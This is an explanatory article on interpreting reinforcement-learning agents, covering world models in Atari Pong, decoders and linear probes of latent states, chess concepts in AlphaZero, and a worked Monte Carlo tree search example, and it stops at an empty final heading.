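# Interpretability of learned world models and decision traces in reinforcement-learning agents

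## Game-playing agents, their world models, and what it means to inspect them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Games have long been its main testing ground because they have scores and written rules and can be played millions of times. The best-known agents play Go, chess and Atari video games at or above human level. Most are neural networks, large sets of numbers that training adjusts, and a person cannot tell why a move is good just by reading those numbers. Interpretability is the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs.

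Researchers study two things in game-playing agents. Some agents learn a world model, a component that predicts how the game changes after an action, and researchers want to know whether its predictions are right. For every agent, they also want a readable and reliable record of what it computes before each move. These goals are separate because an agent may have an excellent world model but not base its moves on it, and even an exact record of a decision may show that the agent acted on a mistake.

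### The reinforcement-learning loop in Pong

Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, is small enough to show the whole loop. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. The agent moves the right paddle and a fixed program moves the left one. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent has six actions: stay, up and down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset.

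At every time step the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen. Its policy, the rule that turns each observation into probabilities over actions, might give 70% to up, 20% to stay and 10% to down. The agent draws one action from these probabilities. The game then advances and returns a new image and a reward, which is +1 if the opponent has just missed, −1 if the agent has, and 0 otherwise. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards a trajectory when it comes from the real game, and a rollout when a model generates it.

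An observation contains less than the full state of the game. A still image of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction or speed, so most agents work from more than one frame. For instance, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on stacks of four frames in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Other agents carry memory from one step to the next.

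The sum of the rewards is the return, and over a full game of Pong it lies between −21 and 21. Training usually relies on a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, set γ to 0.997 for their agent DreamerV3. At that setting, a point won 100 steps from now counts as about 0.74 of a point, and one won 1,000 steps from now counts as about 0.05. If the agent will lose a point in 50 steps and win one in 200, with no other rewards, its discounted return is −0.86 + 0.55, or about −0.31.

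The value of a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its present policy π:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the state at step t is s, and π chooses the actions]

The E denotes an average over all possible random outcomes. No agent has access to the true average, so a network learns to estimate it, and that estimate is the agent's value function. In Pong, a good value function drops as soon as the ball is out of the paddle's reach, many frames before the −1 arrives. Value also depends on the policy. A fast ball into the corner lowers the value for a policy that often misses such balls, but has little effect for one that always returns them.

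### The parts of a world model

"World model" means different things in different fields. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, found that the term refers to video generators in computer vision and to text-based simulations in research on language agents. The core meaning it extracts is the one used in reinforcement learning, where a world model predicts the next state from a state and an action.

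*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reduces a world model to two parts. An encoder turns the observations and actions so far into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the game situation. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and computes the next latent state. For Pong, the vector might hold several hundred numbers, none of them labeled "ball". Most agents add prediction heads, small networks that use the latent state to compute something of interest, such as the coming reward, the value, or whether the game is about to end. A head that turns the latent state back into an image is called a decoder.

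DreamerV3 has all of these parts. In each step of Pong, it first updates its memory from the previous memory, latent code and action. A predictor then uses the memory alone to predict the latent code of the next frame. When that frame arrives, the encoder computes the actual code, and training pulls the predicted and actual codes towards each other. The memory and actual code are the inputs to the heads that predict reward and the end of the game, and to the decoder, which reconstructs the frame. To make a rollout, the system uses the predicted code instead of encoding a real frame, then repeats the step with its own output as input. Errors can build up because no data from the real game corrects them.

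### What different models learn to predict

The learned models that are easiest to inspect are trained to reproduce the game's images, so a person can watch their predictions as video. DreamerV3 is one example, because its decoder must reconstruct each frame. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), first compresses each frame into a few tokens from a learned vocabulary. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues that such compression may discard visual details that matter for play. It presents DIAMOND, an agent whose world model generates images by diffusion, a technique common in image generators. The concern is plausible in Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels and play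 depends on tracking it.

MuZero's model does not produce images that can be inspected. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only rewards, values and the policy's choice of moves. Because the training loss has no term for images, the latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, nor match the true state of the game. The aim is value equivalence, which means that the model should predict rewards and values correctly, whether or not it predicts what the game looks like. For example, once the ball in Pong has passed the paddle and can't be returned, the exact height at which it leaves the screen doesn't affect the score, so a value-equivalent model may discard it.

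A model can also consist of rules in program code or plain language. In a model of Pong, for example, one line might reverse the ball's horizontal direction whenever the ball and paddle overlap. A person can check that line against the game without any special tools, although a readable rule may still be wrong.

Model-free agents train without a component for predicting the next state. They learn a policy, a value function or both directly from play, and many strong Atari agents are of this type. They may still contain predictions. Oh uses the term "implicit world model" for cases where a network's learned representations contain predictive structure but there is no separate dynamics function to run. Researchers who suspect an implicit model have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

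### How agents use a model when they act

MuZero uses its model to run Monte Carlo tree search before every move. The search starts from the current position and the policy network's initial estimate of which moves are promising. Each simulation follows a branch of moves already in the tree. At every fork, it favours moves that have scored well, that the policy network gave a high probability, or that the search has seldom tried; the section on search trees gives the formula. At the end of the branch, the dynamics network computes one new position and the value head scores it. The search then uses that score to update the average for every move along the branch. Good moves collect more visits as the simulations continue. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the agent samples its move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero searches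 in much the same way but uses the real rules of the game instead of a learned dynamics network.

DreamerV3 and IRIS instead use their world models to train the policy. It practices in imagined rollouts, 16 steps long in DreamerV3, without taking steps in the real game. When it plays the real game, the policy picks each action directly, "without lookahead" as Hafner and colleagues put it. DreamerV3's policy still uses the world model's encoder output and memory to choose an action, but not its predicted futures. People who inspect these agents can overlook this because the predicted futures are the most attractive thing to show.

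### Decision traces

A decision trace is a record of intermediate quantities offered as an account of how an agent chose a single action. Common forms differ in how closely they are tied to the choice itself.

| Form of trace | What a person sees | Does the agent compute it in order to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Search tree | Moves and positions that the search tried, with visit counts and values | Yes, in agents that search |
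| Imagined rollout | Predicted frames, one after another | Not in DreamerV3 or IRIS, which use rollouts for training |
| Activation readout | A game variable, such as the height of the ball, recovered from the network's activations | The activations, if they lie on the path to the action; the readout itself, no |
| Heat map | The screen, brighter where some method scores a region as important to the output | No; a researcher makes the map afterwards |
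| Written reasons | Sentences or program code | Only if the text feeds into the choice |

Activation readouts rely on a probe, a small model trained to predict a known game variable from a network's activations. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) fitted linear probes to the world models of IRIS and DIAMOND and checked the probes' predictions against the true values in the Atari machine's memory. In Pong, the probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These results are strong evidence about the world models but much weaker evidence about how either agent picks a move. IRIS's policy takes redrawn frames as input, and in real play it never receives the vectors inside the transformer.

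*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examines a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with an unreturnable shot. From watching it play, the researchers had concluded that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But in their heat map, little besides the agent's paddle lit up while the ball was approaching, and the ball stayed dark. They took this as a sign that the agent exploited the game's predictability. Delfosse and colleagues studied other agents and obtained heat maps in which the ball and both paddles lit up. The two results need not conflict, since different networks can learn different habits. But neither map shows why a bright region matters or what the network does with it.

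In some agents, the decision trace is closer to the computation itself. Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them such as distances and speeds, and then pass these through a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In the skiing game, one agent steers right because the signed distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. The path through the tests is the computation that selected the action, at least from the list of objects onward.

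### Model accuracy and faithfulness

Model accuracy is how closely a world model's predictions match the real game, while faithfulness is how closely a trace or explanation matches the computation that produced the agent's action. Researchers can test accuracy with just the game and the model, ignoring the policy. To test faithfulness, they need the agent and the trace, and they use the game only as a source of situations to try.

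The vocabulary in the literature is not uniform. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model "faithful" when it matches its environment, which is accuracy in the terms used here. Their definition is nonetheless the clearest statement of what full accuracy would demand. Write F(s, a) for the state that the real game reaches from state s after action a, e(s) for the latent vector that the encoder assigns to s, and d for the dynamics network. For every state and action it must hold that

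d(e(s), a) = e(F(s, a))

In Pong, encoding the current game state and having the dynamics network predict the effect of "up" must give the same vector as pressing "up" in the real game and encoding the resulting state. Different game states must also have different vectors. Otherwise, a useless model that assigned the same vector to every state would meet the first condition.

MuZero's model does not have to reproduce the picture or the full state, because value equivalence lets it merge states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the score. Whether the model is accurate therefore depends on whether it is judged on the picture, the full state, or the rewards and values.

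*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish models of the game from models of the agent. A model of the environment predicts future observations from future actions, whereas a model of the agent predicts future actions from future observations, and the two can need very different internal states. In the paper's example, the environment has one hidden bit, and the agent gets only noisy readings of it. One action resets the bit by a coin toss and the other leaves it alone. To predict the readings under every possible sequence of actions, a model must distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief about the bit, because each further reading shifts the odds. But if the agent is a simple controller that resets the bit, holds it for one or two steps and resets it again, its three memory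 modes are enough to predict its actions. A complete model of this environment would not include the controller's habits, nor would the three modes be enough to model the environment. The result concerns ideal models rather than the traces that people inspect, but it shows that a description of the environment won't automatically serve as a description of the agent, or the reverse.

A decision trace can be faithful even when the world model behind it is inaccurate. Suppose an agent plays Pong by searching with a learned model, and the model wrongly predicts that the ball will reverse direction in mid-court. "Stay" looks safe in the search tree, so the agent stays and loses the point. The tree is a faithful trace because the false prediction did determine the move, and it is valuable because an engineer can use it to see what to repair. Lu and colleagues saw a spurious reversal of the ball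 in the world model of Simulus, one of several strong agents in which they found weak world models. Simulus trains inside its model, however, and the searching agent in this example is hypothetical.

IRIS provides the opposite case. Micheli and colleagues gave its world model the first two frames of a real Pong exchange and the true actions, and had it predict the rest. After 120 games of training, the predicted frames reproduced the path of the ball, the movements of both paddles, and the scoreboard change after the point. One well-chosen sequence does not establish accuracy in general. But even a correct prediction would be an unfaithful explanation if someone displayed it beside one of the agent's moves as the reason for the move, because the policy of IRIS does not use predicted frames when it acts.

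Agents can rely on unexpected features of a game. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the two. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, their trained agents fell to the level of random play. The agents had apparently learned to use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. The heat maps did highlight that paddle, but it was one of several bright regions, and the overall pattern suggested that the agents were sensibly tracking the ball. A screen without an opponent is also unlike anything in training, and that unfamiliarity alone might disrupt a network, but the decision-tree agent makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Its tests compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.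 After the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects, the method produced an agent that could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

### Completeness, usefulness and readability

A trace is complete if it contains every quantity that affected the agent's choice. A trace can be faithful in what it includes and still omit most of these quantities. For example, if an agent's choice depends on both the ball and the opponent's paddle, a trace that mentions only the ball is faithful but incomplete.

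People also want a trace to help them predict what the agent will do, especially in situations they have not yet seen. Making a trace more complete often makes it less useful for this. No one could predict a move from a printout of every activation in the network, even though it omits nothing. The short rule "the agent keeps its paddle level with the opponent's" omits a great deal, but people can use it to predict most moves and to foresee that the agent will have trouble when the opponent stands still.

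Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle rise and fall together, so the rule "the agent follows the ball" would predict the moves of a paddle-following agent almost as well as the true rule. Both rules would pass a test on ordinary games, so distinguishing them requires a situation that separates the ball from the paddle, such as an invisible opponent.

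A readable trace can lack any of these properties, because the process that makes it readable does not check it against the game or the agent's computation. A decoder trained to produce frames that resemble Pong can draw a sharp ball in the wrong place. Heat-map methods produce bright regions for any network, and a language model can attach a fluent sentence to any move. Suppose it writes, "the paddle moves up because the ball will arrive near the top". If the ball arrives near the bottom, the prediction is inaccurate. If the policy responded to the opponent's paddle instead, the explanation is unfaithful and incomplete, and a reader who trusts it will expect the agent to keep returning the ball when the opponent disappears from the screen.

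## Reading the game state out of an agent's internal vectors

Decoders and probes turn an agent's latent state into something a person can check, either a picture of the game or a single named quantity. Researchers have to train both on examples, and their output can be convincing for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

### How a decoder learns to draw the game

To train a decoder D, researchers collect frames o from the game, compute the latent state z for each one, and adjust D until its pictures resemble the originals. The usual loss is the squared difference between the two, summed over all pixels:

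loss = ‖D(z) − o‖²

The main choice is whether this loss also changes the encoder, as it does in DreamerV3. There, errors in the picture pass back through the decoder into the encoder, which learns to store the information needed to redraw the frame. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which removes the decoder from DreamerV3, notes that the original relies on it to learn its latent state. DreamerV3's reconstructions therefore show information that the decoder helped put in the latent state.

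Researchers can instead train the decoder separately, without changing the world model. *DINO-WM* (2024), a world model for planning from images, uses its decoder only in this way, so the decoded images show information that the decoder's training did not put into the latent state. *MuDreamer* (2024), a variant of Dreamer, trains its decoder alongside the model but blocks the decoder's error signal from reaching the other parts. Any agent trained without a decoder needs a separate one, including MuZero, which is covered in its own section below.

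Training a decoder jointly with an agent can help or hurt the agent's performance. DINO-WM planned worse when the decoder's loss also trained its prediction network. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a study of robot control, found that the policy improved more when the world model was trained with a decoder. The paper suggests that planning benefits from a compact state while policy learning benefits from extra detail, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that rule. Retraining with a decoder also changes the agent, so the decoded images are weak evidence about the original.

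### Objects that the latent state does not contain

A decoder's own weights can store facts about the game. Pong's walls look the same in every frame, so a decoder can learn to draw them regardless of the vector it receives. It can also fill in details that change between frames if the training frames make them predictable.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a small triangle that moves and turns. The researchers trained versions of a world model in which the actions controlled nothing, only the triangle's position, or both its position and its angle. They froze each encoder and trained a decoder on its output. With full control, the decoder drew a sharp triangle in the right place at the right angle. With control over position only, the latent state lost the angle, and the decoder drew a blurred, nearly symmetrical blob in the right place. With no control, it drew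 an average of the places where the triangle tended to be. The blur results from the squared loss, because when a vector is compatible with several pictures, their average gives the lowest expected error.

Blur is therefore a useful sign that the latent state lacks information, but some decoders produce sharp images anyway. A decoder that samples its images, as diffusion models do, learns to produce a single sharp, typical image, so it could draw a crisp triangle at an arbitrary angle if the latent state lacked the angle. Correlations between objects can also hide missing information. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a decoder could use the paddle to place the ball at about the right height even if the encoder had discarded the ball.

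A missing or blurred object may also be due to the decoder. *LePlanner* (2026) trained a separate decoder for each of two tasks. In a navigation task with two rooms, the decoder reproduced held-out frames almost perfectly, so the researchers could attribute errors in its pictures of predicted states to the world model. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the decoder did only 3.7 times better than a constant average picture. Its pictures showed where the block was, but the researchers did not treat their blur as evidence about the world model. When the ball vanishes from a predicted Pong frame, as it did for Lu and colleagues, researchers should first check that the decoder can draw the ball from real frames.

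### A probe for the ball in Pong

A probe avoids the problem of drawing a whole screen because it predicts just one variable. A linear probe for the ball's horizontal position computes

ŷ = w·z + b

The probe multiplies each number in the latent state z by its weight in w, then adds the results and a constant b. Suppose the latent state has only two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, the weights are 100 and 50, and b is 40. The probe then predicts that the ball is 50 − 10 + 40 = 80 pixels from the left edge.

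To find the weights, researchers let the agent play many games and record the latent state in each frame. They also record the ball's true position y from the Atari machine's memory. With the agent frozen, they choose w and b to minimize

(1/N)·Σ(yₙ − w·zₙ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the average squared error over N frames. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns.

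The test needs episodes that the probe has not seen. Neighboring frames are almost identical, so a probe trained on frames 500 and 502 would do well on frame 501 even if it had learned nothing general. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by assigning whole episodes to either training or testing. The usual score on the test frames is

R² = 1 − Σ(yₙ − ŷₙ)² / Σ(yₙ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average true position. If the ball is at 40, 80 and 120 pixels in three test frames and the probe predicts 44, 78 and 118, the squared errors add up to 24. Always guessing the average, 80, gives a total of 3,200, so R² is 1 − 24/3,200, or about 0.99. A probe that predicts 120, 80 and 40 scores −3, because it is worse than a constant guess.

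Even a high R² can leave errors that matter in play. If the ball's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, an R² of 0.97 means a typical error of about 7 pixels.

Three controls help rule out other explanations for a good score. The first shuffles the targets, so each latent state is paired with the ball position from some other frame. The probe should then score zero or less, and a clearly positive score points to a flaw in the test. The second fits the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some information about the screen, so only the improvement over it is evidence of learning. The third fits the probe directly to raw pixels. If that works equally well, the variable was already readable without the network's processing.

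### What probes found in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang used all three controls on IRIS and DIAMOND, with 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Zhang fitted a linear probe and a small neural network, the nonlinear probe, to every layer. The best layers gave these R² values in Breakout:

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
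|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled targets | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

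The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are weak evidence about the world models, because a probe on raw pixels does just as well. The ball results are more informative, since probes can read the ball only from the trained models, but this contrast may be exaggerated. A 64 × 64 color frame contains 12,288 numbers, more than the number of frames in the sample, so a probe on raw pixels can easily overfit. Scores far below zero are a sign of overfitting. The paper also does not state whether its five-fold test kept whole episodes together. If it didn't, near-duplicate frames in both the training and test sets could have raised the models' scores.

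*LeWorldModel* (2026) explains that a linear probe tests whether a variable is directly accessible, while a nonlinear probe can also find it when it is entangled with other information. Because the gaps between the two were small, Zhang concluded that the models represent the game approximately linearly. In Pong, the nonlinear probe raised R² for the ball from 0.97 to 0.995 in IRIS and from 0.98 to 0.99 in DIAMOND. For IRIS, that reduces the typical error in the 40-pixel example from 7 pixels to 3, which could matter in a game where the paddle can narrowly miss the ball.

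The choice of layer also affects the result. In Breakout, the part of IRIS that compresses each frame into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85. In DIAMOND, the linear probe worked best at the network's narrowest point. At one later layer, the linear probe's R² fell to −0.27 while the nonlinear probe's reached 0.91. A researcher using only a linear probe might have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

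Both models tracked the ball better in Pong than in Breakout. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler screen. Another possible explanation for the vertical position is that a probe could get the ball's height almost right by reading the opponent's paddle, which Breakout doesn't have. The horizontal position is a better test in Pong because neither paddle moves sideways.

Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token's computation draws on other tokens. Each frame consists of 16 tokens in a 4 × 4 grid. The four most selective heads concentrated on different regions of the grid, which Zhang took as a sign that they divide the work of tracking objects. Zhang then replaced the tokens one at a time. In Breakout, the most disruptive replacement was of a token that covers part of the score and bricks, which changed about half of the predicted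 tokens. In Pong, a token's importance had little to do with its distance from the ball. The attention maps show which tokens each head draws on, but not what information it extracts or how that information is used.

Zhang's probes covered only two flat Atari games, a narrow basis for claims about world models in general, and did not test for speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested for both position and velocity in three simple control tasks, using DreamerV3 and two other world models. They compared each probe's error with that of one trained on shuffled targets. For positions, the error was 0–7% of this baseline in most cases, compared with 3–22% for velocities. Velocity errors were clearly higher for models that learned from images than for models that received the true state, probably because a single image does not show speed.

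### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In the landmark study of this kind, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed the network that supplies AlphaZero's move probabilities and values, without its search. The network had learned chess without seeing any human games. The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 or 0. They took graded scores for concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

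The researchers computed each concept's value for positions from human games, fitted linear probes on up to 100,000 of these positions, and tested them on 30,000 more. A penalty drove most of the probe weights to zero, so each probe used only a small share of the activations. They scored probes for graded concepts by R². For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of each answer and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect accuracy scored 1. They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network from different points in training. The resulting charts show at which layer, and at what point in training, a concept becomes readable. Layer 0, which is the raw input, and training step 0, which is an untrained network, serve as controls.

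Many concepts remained hard to read until about training step 32,000 of 1 million. From that point on, scores rose quickly across the early layers and usually leveled off around the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. AlphaZero's play improved over the same period. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, and former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, judged that the earlier copy understood the value of pieces only crudely. The network also encoded whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, which hints at the lookahead discussed in a later section.

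The researchers also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, so its score for the position ignores the coming capture. AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account already.

In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a few concepts scored near zero throughout, and that the poorly predicted ones disproportionately involved pawns. AlphaZero may still take pawn structure into account. Pawns usually outnumber other pieces, so information about them may be spread across many squares, and a probe limited to a few activations could miss it. Most concepts had stopped becoming easier to read by the second half of the network, which remained largely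 unexplained.

Testing an agent's activations for a list of human concepts can find only the concepts on that list. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without human labels, and studied whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them.

### A drone that reports its own position

Researchers can also train an agent to make its latent state readable. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam et al., 2025) controls a racing drone with a variant of DreamerV3. Its decoder outputs named physical quantities, including position, velocity, camera angle and maximum motor speed, instead of reconstructing images. The simulator supplies the true values during training. The decoder trains together with the world model, so it shapes the latent state as well as revealing it.

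In simulated flights, the position estimates were typically off by 10–15 cm and the velocity estimates by about 0.5 m/s. The model estimated maximum motor speed well but failed on drag, where its estimates were no better than knowing the range of values used in training. On a real flight with a failing battery, its estimate of maximum motor speed followed the actual drop of about 30%.

Engineers can use the readout for debugging by feeding the recorded observations and actions from a flight into a revised model and checking whether its position estimates improve, without flying again. The software also uses the decoded position during flight, switching to the next section of the flight plan when the position indicates that the drone has passed a gate. On one flight, the estimate never crossed the threshold and the researchers had to abort, after which they moved the threshold by 15 cm. The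 policy itself, however, reads the latent state rather than the decoded position, and some training runs gave less accurate estimates of the physical parameters without making flight noticeably worse.

### From information present to information used

A successful probe shows that a variable can be recovered from a vector, but the agent may not use that variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that the probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the variable, that later layers may ignore the information, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise. Held-out data and shuffled targets guard against fitting noise, but they cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the variable.

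A probe score may be a poor predictor of performance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working versions of a world model on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. A linear probe recovered the state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 in every version, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A model that can be probed accurately can also produce inaccurate rollouts, as the section on imagined play explains.

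To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the latent state and observe what happens next. A natural choice is to move z along w, the direction that raises the probe's predicted value fastest. In the two-number example, adding 0.16 and 0.08 to the latent state gives 0.66 and −0.12, and the probe's prediction moves from 80 to 100 pixels. Researchers then check whether the network behaves as though the ball were 20 pixels farther to the right, since the probe's prediction changes by construction and is not evidence about the network.

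Zhang made changes of this kind halfway through IRIS's transformer in Breakout. Larger pushes along the probe directions produced larger changes in the predicted tokens, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the confirmation Zhang took it to be that the model uses the variables, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably disturb a network more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same length. The paper also measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to the expected place. Pushing along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of pushing along the ball direction, which Zhang interpreted as greater reliance on the paddle. But pushes of equal length in the latent state can correspond to different distances on the screen, so the comparison doesn't show which object the model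 relies on more.

A convincing intervention would move the predicted ball by the right amount, leave the paddle and score unchanged, and have much more effect than a random change to the vector. If researchers try to erase the ball's position, they also need to confirm that no trace of it remains elsewhere in the vector. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes these requirements as completeness and selectivity. Selectivity can be difficult in chess, for example. If a queen is shielding its king from check, no legal change to the position can move the queen out of danger without also exposing the king. Researchers can edit the activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into a state it never normally reaches, where its output means little.

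Interventions can also find what probes miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects for ones from another image changed the answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count from the original tokens. In the final layer, the probe could read the count from the object tokens, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

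Even an ideal version of Zhang's intervention would show only how IRIS's world model makes predictions, because IRIS's policy never receives the vectors Zhang changed. DreamerV3's policy does receive the latent state, so a researcher could test the agent's decision directly by shifting the ball's encoded position and checking whether the paddle moves to meet it.

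## Search trees as records of a decision

A search tree is a stronger kind of trace than the output of a probe, which may be a quantity the agent never uses. The agent builds the tree to choose a move, and anyone who has the tree can recompute the choice. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), is the simplest case. It searches with the true rules of the game, so every position in its tree is the one the moves would actually produce. If the search leads to a bad move, the network evaluated positions wrongly or the search left out positions that mattered.

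### The four steps of a simulation

The nodes of the tree are positions and its branches are moves. At first the tree holds only the current position. Each simulation then goes through selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

During selection, the search takes the move with the highest score, does the same in the position that follows, and continues until it arrives at a position that isn't yet in the tree. The score of a move a is

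Q(a) + c·P(a)·√(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move. P(a) is the policy prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(a) is the move's visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through it, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search follows the prior at first and the values later. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues) gives MuZero's c as 1.25 plus a term that grows so slowly that c is still only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

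Expansion adds the newly reached position to the tree. The network then evaluates the position in a single pass, outputting a prior for each legal move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Traditional MCTS has no value network and instead plays the game to the end from the new position, often with random moves, and uses the result.

Backup carries the new value v back along the path. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives the standard update for each step of the path:

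N ← N + 1, then Q ← ((N − 1)·Q + v) / N

If a move has averaged 0.2 over four visits and a fifth simulation returns −0.3, its average falls to 0.1. In a two-player game, the sign of v flips at every level because a position that is good for one side is bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the agent chooses by visit count rather than average score, because a high average can come from a single lucky evaluation. A move collects many visits only if its score holds up as the search goes deeper. In the example below, the agent plays the most visited move.

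### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For simplicity, assume every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every one through B 0.4, and every one through C 0.0. In a real search, these values would change as each visit reached a new position further down the tree. Let c be 1.25, and let Q be 0 for a move without visits. Before the first simulation, ΣN is 0, so all three scores are 0 and the search takes A, the move with the highest prior.

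| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.375 | 0.250 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 0.530 | 0.354 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.725 | 0.433 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.500 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.566 | 0.610 | 0.559 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.610 | 0.584 | 0.612 | C | 2, 4, 1 |
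| 8 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.331 | A | 3, 4, 1 |

In the third simulation, for example, ΣN is 2 and its square root is 1.414. B has no visits yet, so its score is 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 1.414 / 1, or 0.530. A's two visits have reduced its second term to 0.295, and adding its average value of 0.1 gives a score of only 0.395, so the search selects B. B's value turns out to be 0.4, and the search selects it in the next three simulations as well. B ends with four visits and A with three, so the agent plays B although the network gave A a higher prior probability.

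### Reading the tree

The main line starts at the current position and follows the most visited move at each step. It shows how the agent expects both sides to continue. The other branches show moves the agent considered and rejected. In chess, the branch under a tempting capture might contain the reply that wins the piece back, with the estimated value dropping at that reply.

Comparing priors with visits shows where the search changed the network's initial ranking of actions. In the example, A had a prior of 0.5 but received only three of the eight visits, while B had a prior of 0.3 and received four. If the record keeps the order of the simulations, it also shows that B matched A's visit count in the fourth simulation and passed it in the fifth. With only three simulations, the agent would have played A.

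However, visit counts do not rank moves by quality. A has a quarter of B's value but nearly as many visits, because A's prior led the search to keep returning to it. If we rerun the example with a value of 0.2 for B, A gets four visits, B three and C one, and the agent plays A even though B's estimated value is twice A's. Such reruns are interventions in the sense used earlier, and few traces allow them so easily. The reader changes one number in the record, repeats the arithmetic and learns whether the decision depended on that number.

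### What the tree omits

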